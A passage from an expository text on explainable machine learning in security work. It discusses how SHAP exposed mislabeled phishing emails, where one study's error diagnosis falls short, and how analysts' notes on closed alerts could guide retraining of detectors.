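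The same analysis also helped expose errors in the data. The model's confident predictions contradicted 9,834 of 54,743 labels. Some of these emails were obvious scams labeled as legitimate, including one promising "SERIOUS MONEY", and SHAP showed that the model had reacted to the words a person would notice. The true number of wrong labels is uncertain because the count relies on the model's own predictions.

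Bobe and colleagues' diagnosis of the missed detections is plausible but incomplete. They picked representative examples by hand, and a newsletter with a professional style is a poor substitute for a phishing email that imitates one. They also did not retrain the model to see whether the errors disappeared. Drichel and Meyer went further by testing the "www." prefix on malicious names, which let them measure a fault that the heatmaps had led them to suspect.

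Analysts can still contribute to such repairs. A participant in the study by Mink and colleagues suggested that a security expert and a machine-learning expert should review a model's features together, since the security expert can tell which ones make no sense and the machine-learning expert can change them. In the invented false alarm, the analyst could record "initials of a former partner" when closing the alert. If fifty closed alerts had similar notes, a developer would have good reason to add more harmless acronyms to the training data.
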